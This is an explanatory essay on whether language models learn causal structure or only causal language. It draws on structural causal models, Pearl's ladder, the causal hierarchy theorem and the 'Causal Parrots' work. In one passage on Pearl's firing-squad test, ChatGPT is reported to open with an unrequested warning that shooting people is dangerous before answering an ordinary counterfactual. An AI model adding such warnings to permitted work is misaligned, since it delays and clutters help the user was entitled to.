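# Can neural networks learn causal structure, or only the language of causation?

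## Causal structure, causal language and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes on examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, and they can answer questions about causes, such as why a bridge fell or whether a higher interest rate would have held prices down. Researchers disagree about what the networks have learned that lets them answer. Some think they have learned causal structure, meaning which variables influence which and by what mechanism, so that one can work out the effects of a change. Others think they have learned causal language, meaning statements about causes and effects and the patterns in how people make them.

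The distinction matters to AI forecasters because the same test scores lead to different predictions under each view. A system that has learned causal structure should also reason well about drugs, policies and machines that nobody has written about. If it has learned only the language, it should do badly on those, even though it does well on the ones people have written about.

### A barometer and a storm

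A falling barometer needle is a good predictor of a storm some hours later. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, because the needle and the weather both respond to air pressure.

A structural causal model (SCM) puts this into equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. Let Pressure be 1 when the air pressure is low, Needle be 1 when the reading is low, and Storm be 1 when a storm comes; otherwise each is 0. Then:

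- Pressure = U₁
- Needle = Pressure × U₂
- Storm = Pressure × U₃

The three U terms are the noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Suppose they vary independently and, using invented numbers, that U₁ is 1 on 20% of days, U₂ is 1 on 90% (on the other days the needle sticks) and U₃ is 1 on 70% (when the air is moist enough). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines an SCM in general as a set of background variables, a probability distribution over them, the variables inside the model, and one function for each variable inside the model. The functions run one way, so the equation for Needle determines the needle from the pressure, and we may not reverse it to get the pressure from the needle.

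The diagram Needle ← Pressure → Storm has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. The needle is low only when pressure is low, so a storm follows on 70% of days with a low needle, compared with 14% of all days.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. To set the needle to 1 in the model, we replace the equation for Needle with Needle = 1 and leave the other two equations unchanged. The model then gives a storm on 14% of days, the same as without the intervention. So P(Storm | Needle=1) is 0.70 and P(Storm | do(Needle=1)) is 0.14, and they differ because of the confounder.

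Some deliberate acts are not interventions in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who watches the pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match. The dial and the storm stay correlated, although the dial doesn't cause the storm. Setting the dial by a coin toss would break the correlation, which is also why clinical trials assign drugs at random.

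The barometer has no effect on the weather. In other cases, an action has the opposite effect from the one that observation suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, and only 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The confounder is a natural resistance to the disease, which makes patients more likely to show the symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest.

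A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose that yesterday the needle fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if someone had jammed the needle? We first recover the noise from what happened. The low needle and the storm together mean that U₁, U₂ and U₃ were all 1. We then replace the needle's equation with Needle = 0 and recompute the storm from the recovered noise. The storm still comes, with certainty. This differs from the intervention's 14% because that figure describes an average day, while the counterfactual keeps yesterday's facts fixed. Papineau (1978) contrasted the barometer with a real cause: rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen, but not if the water vapour had failed to condense.

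The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these kinds of question into a three-level ladder of causation. The table shows questions about the barometer alongside questions about smoking. The last two smoking questions come from *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder.

| Level | Barometer question | Answer in the model | Smoking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | The needle is low. How likely is a storm? | 70% | Do smokers get cancer more often? |
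| Intervention (doing) | I push the needle down. How likely is a storm? | 14% | What if we ban cigarettes? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | The needle fell and it stormed. Would it have stormed with the needle jammed? | Yes | What if I had not been smoking the past 2 years? |

Anyone who can answer the questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the reverse is false for almost every SCM.

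### What a language model trains on

Training starts with a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Developers next fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and each reply gets a score from human raters, a second model that imitates such raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

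### Two hypotheses about the result

On the causal-structure hypothesis, training on text leaves a reusable representation of mechanisms in the weights. A network with such a representation of the barometer would use the same internal representation of pressure to forecast from a reading, to work out what happens when someone moves the needle with a finger, and to say what would have happened if the needle had been jammed. Networks can hold such a representation. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that for any SCM with finitely many discrete values and no causal loops, some arrangement of neural networks reproduces all three levels exactly. The proof does not show whether training on text ever produces such an arrangement.

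Under the causal-language hypothesis, a network's weights store statistics of causal statements: which effects people name after which causes, how confidently, and in what sort of text. The best-known version is in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023). For example, a learner could use paired measurements to establish that temperature falls with altitude, or it could take that conclusion from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and reproducing it was the best way to reduce training error. They also guess that fine-tuning changes only which text supplies the facts.

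Asking a network whether smoking causes cancer doesn't show whether it has learned causal structure or only causal language. A network that represents how smoke damages cells would answer yes, and so would one that had only registered how often "smoking", "causes" and "cancer" appear in that order. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on choosing experiments automatically, explains that relying on word patterns works so well because the people who wrote scientific texts understood the real causal structure, so the patterns in their writing follow it.

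A question from higher up the ladder is no better as a test. "What if we ban cigarettes?" is about an intervention, but public-health writers have discussed it at length, and a network can repeat their answer as easily as it repeats a correlation. A question's level describes what information is needed to answer it, but someone else may already have supplied that information. The barometer is useless as a test item for the same reason. Philosophers have used it for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Probabilistic Causation* discusses it in detail.

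Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that networks can learn causal structure because of how they are trained. A network that processes enormous amounts of text from varied contexts learns which words make a difference to what follows and which make none, much as an experimenter learns by varying one circumstance at a time. But a word can affect which words follow even when the event it describes has no effect on the events they describe. In a text about a barometer, "the needle fell" raises the chance that "storm" appears a few lines later, although the falling needle doesn't cause the storm. Only passages in which someone tampers with a needle and the sky stays clear would show the network that difference, so the argument depends on how much of this text there is and whether the network uses it.

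Both hypotheses can also be true of one model. It might represent mechanisms in one domain, such as how the variables in a computer program change as it runs, but only repeat common sayings about nutrition. Within a single domain, it might have an internal representation of air pressure that determines its forecasts but has no effect when the question mentions a finger on the barometer's needle. People are mixed in the same way. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer accept it on authority and could not name one carcinogen. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines level-1 causal reasoning as retrieving causal knowledge from the weights or the prompt, and level-2 as deducing causal knowledge that may be new. Level-2 is not always the better choice, since retrieval is enough to answer whether smoking causes cancer.

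Much of the research discusses the structure hypothesis under the name "world model". The survey *World Models* (2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions. Researchers use the term more loosely. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term lacks a precise definition and calls the empirical findings mixed. Some of the disagreement is surely about what the term means.

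### Four tests

Evidence that separates the hypotheses has to come from situations in which they predict different behaviour. Four kinds of test do this, each imperfectly.

1. Unseen systems: the model answers correctly about a system that no training text described.
2. Renaming: its answers survive changes of name and wording that leave the causal structure alone.
3. Internal manipulation: researchers find a variable inside the network that stands for something in the system, alter it, and see the answers change as the SCM predicts.
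4. Action: the model reaches goals in an unfamiliar system by choosing what to change.

It is hard to establish that a model has not seen a causal system in training, because nobody can search trillions of tokens for every paraphrase and developers seldom publish their training data. An earlier version of Zečević and colleagues' paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and they suspected, but could not show, that this explained GPT-4's good results on some of their questions. Researchers usually address this problem by inventing a system with made-up variables and randomly chosen arrows, but a model may still be able to answer by following a rule about words. Given "A causes B" and "B causes C", a model that has learned to chain sentences containing "causes" will conclude that A causes C without representing any mechanism. A better question gives the barometer's equations with nonsense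 variable names and asks for the probabilities after seeing a low needle (70%) and after setting it low (14%), which a model cannot get by chaining sentences.

Renaming the variables in a causal question is easy, so researchers often use it as a test. Zečević and colleagues asked about chains of rising temperatures, melting poles and rising seas, and then about chains of "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got three of five questions right with the real words and none of six with the invented ones, while GPT-4 got four of five and six of six. With so few questions, they found no significant effect of the names, and both models are long out of date. Raw scores can also mislead, since a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 75% on a related set of questions about chains of letters. A large drop after renaming is fairly strong evidence that the model relied on familiar words, though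 unfamiliar words may simply be harder to process. A pass is weaker evidence that it learned causal structure, because it could also pass by applying a rule about the word "causes", which renaming leaves unchanged.

Internal manipulation requires a standard for saying that a network contains a given variable and uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers one and illustrates it with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, and the candidate world model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. The network uses that model if its computation splits into two steps, from camera image to floor-plan state and from floor-plan state to motor commands. Further conditions exclude cases in which the state is a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

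Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet their criteria by representing the current state of things well, without representing how one thing changes another. A causal version of the criteria must be stricter. For example, a network might have just processed a story in which a hand pushes a barometer's needle down on a fine day. Changing the network's internal variable for pressure from high to low should make its forecast stormier. Changing its variable for the needle's position from low back to high should leave the forecast unchanged, because in the story the hand, not the pressure, determines where the needle is. If changing the needle variable does alter the forecast, the network is still using the needle as a sign of the pressure, even though a hand moved it.

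The case for testing action rests on the old idea that causation "implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary", as Cook and Campbell wrote in a textbook on experimental design quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia. A system that knows the causes of something should therefore be able to use them to change it. Psychologists have a simple puzzle about causes, the blicket detector, in which someone must find out which of several objects turn on a light. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of reasoning in language models, reports that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had difficulty with it, though both models are now old. The puzzle becomes a test of action when the system chooses which objects to try. An agent may still succeed by trial and error, by repeating a sequence of moves that happened to turn on the light. Changing the goal exposes this, because an agent that has worked out which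 objects matter can also keep the light off.

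## What observational data cannot teach a network

Observational data are records of a system that nobody manipulated, such as a year of barometer readings and weather reports. A network can fit such records perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone intervenes, because different causal structures can produce the same records. Neither more records of the same kind nor a larger network removes this problem.

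### Two pairs of models

Suppose two lamps in a shop window, X and Y, are each either on (1) or off (0) on a given evening. In model A, a fair coin decides whether X is on, and a wire makes Y copy it, so Y = X. In model B, a hidden timer Z turns both lamps on or off with equal probability, so X = Z and Y = Z. Under either model, both lamps are on half the time and off half the time, so watching them can't reveal which model is correct, no matter how many evenings are observed.

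Switching X on by hand can show which model is right. In model A, Y comes on as well, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1. In model B, Y still follows the timer, so the probability is 1/2.

A network that learns to predict the records one digit at a time is trained only on "00" and "11". The first digit is unpredictable and the second always matches it, so the lowest possible loss is one bit per evening, and both models reach it. The network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, rather than the records, determine which of the two models it comes to resemble, even if that model is the correct one.

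Experiments can also fail to distinguish between causal models. Let X now be a drug that doctors assign by coin toss, Y recovery, and U an unseen trait of the patient that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In model C, Y = X xor U, where xor gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Patients with U = 0 then recover only if treated, and patients with U = 1 only if untreated. In model D, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. Under both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so a randomised trial of any size gives the same result.

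Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered. Under model C, her U must be 0, and she would have died without the drug. Under model D, her U must be 1, and she would have recovered anyway. If the patient were a machine, an engineer could find out which model is right by resetting it to the same state and running it again with X changed, but nobody can reset a patient.

| Model | Equations | What an observer sees | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | X and Y were both 1. Would Y have been 1 with X = 0? |
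|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X a fair coin, Y = X | X and Y always equal | 1 | No |
| B | X = Z, Y = Z | X and Y always equal | 1/2 | Yes |
| C | Y = X xor U | X and Y independent | 1/2 | No |
| D | Y = U | X and Y independent | 1/2 | Yes |

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such pairs are the normal case. In their terms, level 2 of the ladder collapses to level 1 for a given SCM if every other SCM with the same observational probabilities also has the same interventional ones. The effects of actions in such a system could be worked out from correlations alone. Collapse of level 3 to level 2 is defined in the same way. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them, just as a random number between 0 and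 1 has zero probability of being exactly 1/2.

The theorem does not need the word "almost" between levels 1 and 2, where there are no exceptions. When the variables depend on one another, a rival model in which one hidden cause sets all of them can reproduce the data, as the timer does in model B. When they are independent, a rival model can include an effect that does not show up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half the patients survive whether or not they took the drug, yet giving it to everyone would raise survival to three quarters, because the patients it would save happen not to take it. So one variable can affect another even when the two are uncorrelated.

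The exceptions are between levels 2 and 3, and model A is one of them. In that model, Y copies X without noise, so an experimenter who has set X to each value can answer every counterfactual question. "Almost all" describes the space of possible equations, and systems that people build can be exceptions. Logic circuits and many computer programs, for example, are deterministic by design.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a second version of the theorem that doesn't rely on a choice of measure to define "almost all". In this version, the set of models with a collapse is "meager", the topological counterpart of negligible. It follows that no statistical test can verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones.

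### Neural networks as causal models

Xia and colleagues showed that networks can represent any finite SCM without loops, but they also proved that this ability does not help a network learn the right one. They define a neural causal model as an SCM whose equations are neural networks. Each variable has its own network, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables with a hidden common cause share a random number. For almost every true SCM, some neural causal model fits the observational data exactly but gives wrong answers about interventions.

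*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum for a learner's worst-case error. Suppose two models both fit the data but disagree about some fraction of the possible interventions. A learner sees the same data whichever model is true, so it gives the same answers in both cases, and on every disputed intervention it is wrong in at least one of them. Its error rate is therefore at least half that fraction in one of the two cases. Collecting more observations cannot lower this minimum, because the argument holds for any number of them.

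They illustrate this with images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracks the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, convolutional networks, a standard design for images, made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time. The networks' answers differed from labels based on shape on 26% of these edits, as often as labels based on colour do. An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this, because its images came from the same source as the training images.

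Thomas (2025) uses such results in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* to argue against the view that progress in AI needs mainly more data and larger models. He particularly targets the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow. Models A and B have the same statistics, so a perfect statistical model would still not determine what happens when someone switches on a lamp. This argument correctly shows that matching the statistics does not guarantee the right causal model, but it does not show that networks will fail to learn one. A network biased towards simple mechanisms might choose correctly in most cases that arise in practice. The argument also assumes that the training data are purely observational, but text is not, since people write about what they changed as well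 as what they saw.

### Assumptions that make observation enough

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Scientists do infer causal effects from observational data by adding assumptions about the system that produced it.

One such assumption is a known causal graph, which shows which variables influence which but doesn't give the equations. Xia and colleagues build it into a neural causal model by giving each variable's network only the inputs that the graph allows. To find out whether the graph and the data together determine an effect, they train two copies of the model to fit the data, one while minimizing the effect and the other while maximizing it. If the copies agree, the effect is determined, and they can compute it by replacing the network for the cause, X, with a constant.

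Suppose the graph for the lamps has an arrow from X to Y. Suppose also that the lamps occasionally misbehave, because the method requires every combination of values to occur sometimes. If the graph rules out a hidden common cause, both copies give a probability of about 1 that Y comes on. If it allows one, one copy settles near 1/2, which is model B's answer, and the other near 1, which is model A's. When no variables share a hidden cause, a known graph determines every effect. When some do, it determines some effects and leaves others open. Xia and colleagues tried their method on four graphs that determine the effect being tested and four that leave it open. The graph itself has to come from outside the method.

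Observational data can reveal part of the graph if we assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two influences happen to cancel exactly. The example of the drug whose benefit is hidden in the data violates this assumption. Even with faithfulness and no hidden causes, several graphs are usually consistent with the data. The chain X → Z → Y and the fork X ← Z → Y both make X and Y correlated, and both make them independent once we know Z. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. In the collider X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y are independent but become dependent once we know Z.

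Markov equivalent graphs can imply quite different effects for the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, Y → Z → X, where each variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Both chains produce identical data, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

Observational data can show which of two variables causes the other if we assume that an effect is always some function of its cause plus noise independent of that cause. Suppose X is the roll of a die and Y is X plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The assumption holds with X as the cause but fails with Y as the cause. A Y of 1 or 7 allows only one value of X, while a Y of 3 allows two, so the noise in X would depend on Y. The method fails in some familiar cases. For example, both directions fit equally well when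 the relationship is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed.

Data from several environments can partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a town where half the people have the disease, 90% of those with the symptom have the disease. In a town where a tenth of the people have it, only 50% do. The chance of the symptom given the disease is the same in both towns. This stability identifies the disease as the cause, provided that the towns differ only in how common the disease is and that the disease and symptom have no hidden common cause.

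None of these assumptions is explicit in ordinary next-token training. The architecture and training procedure may favour some causal structures over others, but the network's success then depends on whether those structures fit the system being modelled.

### The kernel obstruction theorem

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) make a broader claim in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. They argue that fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and showing examples in the prompt all leave a language model unable to separate certain causal graphs, whatever the model or dataset. Their task, taken from the Corr2Cause benchmark, gives the model premises about which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal hypothesis. The right answer is yes only if the hypothesis holds in every graph that fits the premises. The text therefore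 contains everything needed to answer, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out a correct answer, and if models must fail here, the cause has to be how they learn.

The proof concerns learners that turn a text into a list of features and score it by a weighted sum of those features. The weight vector has length at most B, and every feature vector has length at most κ. Consider two texts with the same premises, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Suppose their feature vectors, of lengths a and b, point in almost the same direction, so that the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 − δ.

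1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two scores differ by at most B times the distance between the feature vectors.
2. The square of that distance is at most (a − b)² + 2δab.
3. If the vectors are equally long, this is at most 2κ²δ, so the scores differ by at most Bκ√(2δ).

Keeping the scores apart by a margin γ requires B to be at least γ/(κ√(2δ)), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Roy and Parbhoo leave out the condition of equal length in step 3. Without it the bound can fail, because two vectors can point in the same direction and still differ in length. Adding the condition fixes this.

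Proving impossibility from this bound is harder. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks as 1/d², where d is the number of variables, because the premises get longer while the answers differ in only a few tokens. The largest possible gap between scores then shrinks as 1/d. Going from 6 to 24 variables cuts it by a factor of four, which a weight vector four times as long would offset. The same bound also applies to a long contract with and without the word "not", so it isn't specific to causation.

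The features must also stay nearly constant during training. In this "lazy" regime, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a fixed set of features with adjustable multipliers. Outside it, a network learns new features, which could place two nearly identical texts far apart. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that leaving the lazy regime could avoid the obstruction, and they offer their own method as an alternative that needs fewer resources. The obstruction is therefore "intrinsic to the learning paradigm", as they put it, only if fine-tuning is lazy, which they assume without measuring. They also report, from earlier work, that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 92 out of 100 on the original benchmark, which has at most six variables.

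The paper's motivating example is wrong. The paper states that a chain and a fork produce identical premises, require opposite answers and are not Markov equivalent. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, as the paper's own appendix explains. Since the right answer depends on all the graphs that fit the premises, identical premises with the same hypothesis cannot have opposite answers. For the hypothesis "V₁ affects V₃", the answer is no in both cases, because the fork remains possible. The mistake does not affect the bound, which does not depend on the example, but the example cannot show why the task is hard.

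Roy and Parbhoo built an extended benchmark for larger graphs, with 7 to 24 variables. They report that the correct answer to every test item is no. If so, a program that always answered no would score 100%, well above their best system's 83% or 86% (their tables differ). Their fine-tuned model fell to 35% on the largest graphs, which would mean only that it answered yes too often. But a table of statistics lists between 16% and 46% positive answers for the dataset as a whole, so either the description is mistaken or the test items are unrepresentative. Until this is resolved, the results provide little evidence about whether a method can tell true hypotheses from false ones.

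The method, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), starts by asking a language model to propose candidate graphs. Ordinary code then works out what each graph predicts for each possible intervention and picks the question that best divides the candidates, such as whether V₃ changes when someone sets V₁. The language model answers yes or no by a majority of three votes. The code raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats for up to 20 rounds.

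The "interventional oracle" in this procedure is a frozen language model that reads the same premises as before, so no one intervenes on anything. Roy and Parbhoo defend the substitution by assuming that the model's answers are right more than half the time, in which case they carry the same information as an experiment. This assumption fails when the method has to tell a chain from a fork. The premises are the same whichever graph is true, so the model's answers follow the same pattern in both cases, and whatever makes them accurate for one graph makes them inaccurate for the other. Averaged over the two graphs, the model is right half the time, however many votes are taken.

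The supporting proofs also have gaps. To show that the oracle's "yes" and "no" are easy to tell apart, Roy and Parbhoo reuse their upper bound on the difference between scores, but an upper bound cannot show that a difference is large. Their own token-counting argument implies that long premises followed by "yes" should be nearly indistinguishable from the same premises followed by "no". With the settings they used (eight candidates and an error rate of 0.1), their convergence theorem guarantees convergence after one round with a probability of at least 20%. But one yes-or-no answer cannot in general identify one graph out of eight. The proof counts rounds as if every question separated the true graph from all the other candidates at once.

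A-CBO raised scores on the original benchmark from 27 to 73 for the small LLaMA model and from 34 to 93 for GLM-5.1, the strongest model tested. Because the procedure adds no new evidence about the system, the most likely explanation is that models reason better when a program breaks a long deduction into short questions and combines the answers. That would be a useful finding about deduction from stated premises, but it would not show causal discovery from an experiment.

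Khanzadeh and colleagues used a similar loop that does consult the system under study to find out what their image networks were responding to. The procedure keeps a list of candidate explanations, makes an edit to the image for which the candidates give different predictions, runs the network on the result and discards every candidate that predicted wrongly. Once the remaining candidates give the same prediction for every permitted edit, those predictions all match the network's behavior, even for edits that nobody tried. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation was on the list at the start. Some networks bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied, and the procedure could then certify a false conclusion without warning. Twenty more random edits refuted 69% of the certificates at risk of this error.

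## Why text changes the argument, and the claim that models only repeat it

Until a few years ago, the limits of observational data looked like limits of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular account of Pearl's work on causation, Pearl and Mackenzie put the learning machines of the day on the first level of the ladder, along with owls. An owl can predict where a rat will be without knowing why the rat goes there. Similarly, a shop's records show how often people who buy toothpaste also buy dental floss, but not what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Past price rises may have come from shortages that raised prices in every other shop too. Pearl and Mackenzie concluded that deep learning would never answer questions about interventions as long as it used only first-level data and had no causal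 model.

The first condition fails for networks that train on text, and Pearl has since changed his position because of it.

### Pearl and the firing squad

Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl about chatbots in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine. Pearl replied that the ladder's restrictions no longer held, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had not previously considered that a program could cite causal information from its training text without seeing any of the underlying data.

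He had tried ChatGPT on a story from the book. A court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The riflemen fire only on the signal, never miss, and either shot is enough to kill. In equations:

- Signal = Order
- A = Signal
- B = Signal
- Death = A or B

Seeing A fire tells us that B fired too. If we make A fire without a signal, the prisoner dies but B does not fire. Pearl asked the counterfactual question of what would have happened to the dead prisoner if A had refrained. Since the prisoner died, somebody fired, so the captain must have signalled. If we keep the signal but stop A from firing, B still fires and the prisoner still dies.

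ChatGPT first gave a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner. Once the assumptions were spelled out, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+ and correctly identified the case as overdetermination, meaning that the effect had more than one sufficient cause. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, arguing that it had no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He predicted that a user who gave it a structurally identical problem about inoculations would have to start prompting from scratch.

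The A+ answer is weak evidence that ChatGPT reasoned about the structure. The story and its solution had been in print for five years, and a questioner who keeps prompting for an expected answer will often get it. Pearl's denial is also weakly supported, since he inferred it from how much prompting one story took.

Pearl's prediction is more useful because it could turn out to be false. Suppose a health office sends a notice to two nurses, each of whom gives the same child a full dose of vaccine. Would the child be immune if the first nurse had stayed at home? Pearl did not report trying this example, but a model that immediately answers yes without hints would have handled the new case without the help he thought it would need.

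Mackenzie also asked about reinforcement learning, since it gives a program data on interventions. Pearl put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn which of its moves tend to win, but Pearl said it cannot infer anything about a move it has not tried, or about the effect of doing two things together. He is right that separate effects do not in general determine a joint effect. For example, two drugs may each be safe alone but deadly together. His claim about untried moves is too strong, since chess networks routinely score moves in positions they have not encountered before.

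*Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, by Wu and Yu (2025), describes the interview as an admission that the ladder was wrong, and argues that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's critique of AI. GPT-4 did refute the expectation that deep learning would stay on the first level, but not the ladder itself, because Pearl and Mackenzie's claim was about systems that use only first-level data. Wu and Yu think structural causal models are still valuable, and that language models could help with drawing the graph, the hardest part of using them.

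Pearl has held roughly the same view since. In a 2024 episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he said that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text and mix them into a "salad". He did not know how the mixture works, and suggested experimenting on it as a black box. He preferred to test it with the firing squad example rather than large benchmarks, because with four variables he knows the right answer.

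In January 2026, Judea Pearl told the podcaster Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that more data and larger models would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He said that today's models summarise world models that people have already written down, rather than discovering them from data. For example, he said, they learn about medical treatments from doctors' interpretations of hospital records. Harris asked whether developers could put in the records themselves, and Pearl answered that the limits described by his ladder of causation would then apply.

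The limits described by the ladder of causation would apply to language models, but they apply to doctors as well. The remedy in Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* is to bring a causal model to the data, so that a sales manager who understands the market can work out the effect of a price rise from old records. A language model that has learned doctors' causal models from text might do the same with hospital records. The ladder does not rule this out, so Pearl needs another reason for his forecast about scaling.

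### Why the theorem does not block a model trained on text

The nightly log of the two lamps in the shop window looks the same whether a wire makes Y copy X or a hidden timer controls both. Suppose people sometimes switch X on by hand and write down what they see, and a network trains on their notes.

1. The network learns how probable an answer is after a question. This is a first-level quantity, because it describes how often one string of words follows another.
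2. What people write depends on what they did. If there is a wire, the words "I switched X on by hand, and Y was" always continue with "on". If there is a timer, they continue with "on" half the time and "off" the other half.
3. The two cases therefore produce different text, even though they produce identical logs. A network that predicts the text well gives "on" a probability of 1 with the wire and 1/2 with the timer. These are also the values of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) in the two cases.
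4. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns first-level and second-level facts about the same system. Here, first-level facts about the text reveal second-level facts about the lamps.

Tiehen argues in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that causes may be unobservable, but the word "cause" is as observable in a network's training text as the word "red".

Inferring from the text how the lamps work does require assumptions about the writers. Suppose people write only on evenings when Y was on. Every report then ends in "on", whether there is a wire or a timer, and the text is as uninformative as the log. Medical journals create a milder version of this problem when they publish mainly trials in which the treatment worked.

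Counterfactuals are harder still. Nobody could use honest reports of randomised trials to distinguish the earlier drug, which saves half the patients and kills the rest, from one that does nothing. A sentence such as "she would have died without the drug" helps a network only if the writer knew the mechanism from another source. Text contains plenty of counterfactual statements, but many of them are guesses.

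### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues describe the same gap as a loophole in the theorem and define it formally. They call one SCM "meta" with respect to another if observational data from the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, the process that produces the written reports is meta with respect to the lamps.

Their own example starts from a real correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person (r = 0.79), presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins, for wealth, chocolate and prizes. It eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land on 1, and it wins many prizes if the wealth and prize coins both land on 1. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making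 a country eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at a quarter.

The meta-SCM in this example has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph, written as a grid of zeros and ones. The grid has no arrow from chocolate to prizes, so a reader can conclude that forcing chocolate on a country leaves its chance of prizes unchanged. The graph contains no probabilities, so the figure of a quarter has to come from data about the countries. The example therefore does not strictly satisfy the definition, although adding the probabilities to the variable would fix this.

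The existence of meta-SCMs is all that the paper proves. The claim that language models only recite causal facts is a conjecture, which Zečević and colleagues write as follows:

f(Q) = A ⇔ f(Q) minimises training error

Here f is the language model, Q is a causal question and A is the answer that the meta-SCM supplies. The formula leaves out the other half of the conjecture, that the fact was in the training data. A network that had learned how the lamps are wired and used that to answer would also be right and minimise its training error, so the formula could be true of a model that does much more than repeat its training data.

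"Causal Parrots" says that proving its claim that models only repeat causal facts would require identifying the meta-SCM behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that models give those answers. The paper describes the first two steps as infeasible or nearly so, and tests only the third.

The tests used GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous, Meta's OPT and later GPT-4. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and GPT-4 about 90%. GPT-3 wrongly said that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the researchers added the words "is what most people say, but in reality" after this answer, it said that they weigh the same. The added words contain no information about weight, but they occur in text that corrects popular errors. This is probably the paper's clearest sign that a model was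 responding to how people talk.

On 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. GPT-3 also reached 100% when the prompt included several worked examples with different variable names. Zečević and colleagues object that a model may just copy the steps it has seen in the prompt. But applying those steps to new variable names requires following a rule, not just reciting a fact, and the conjecture does not account for that.

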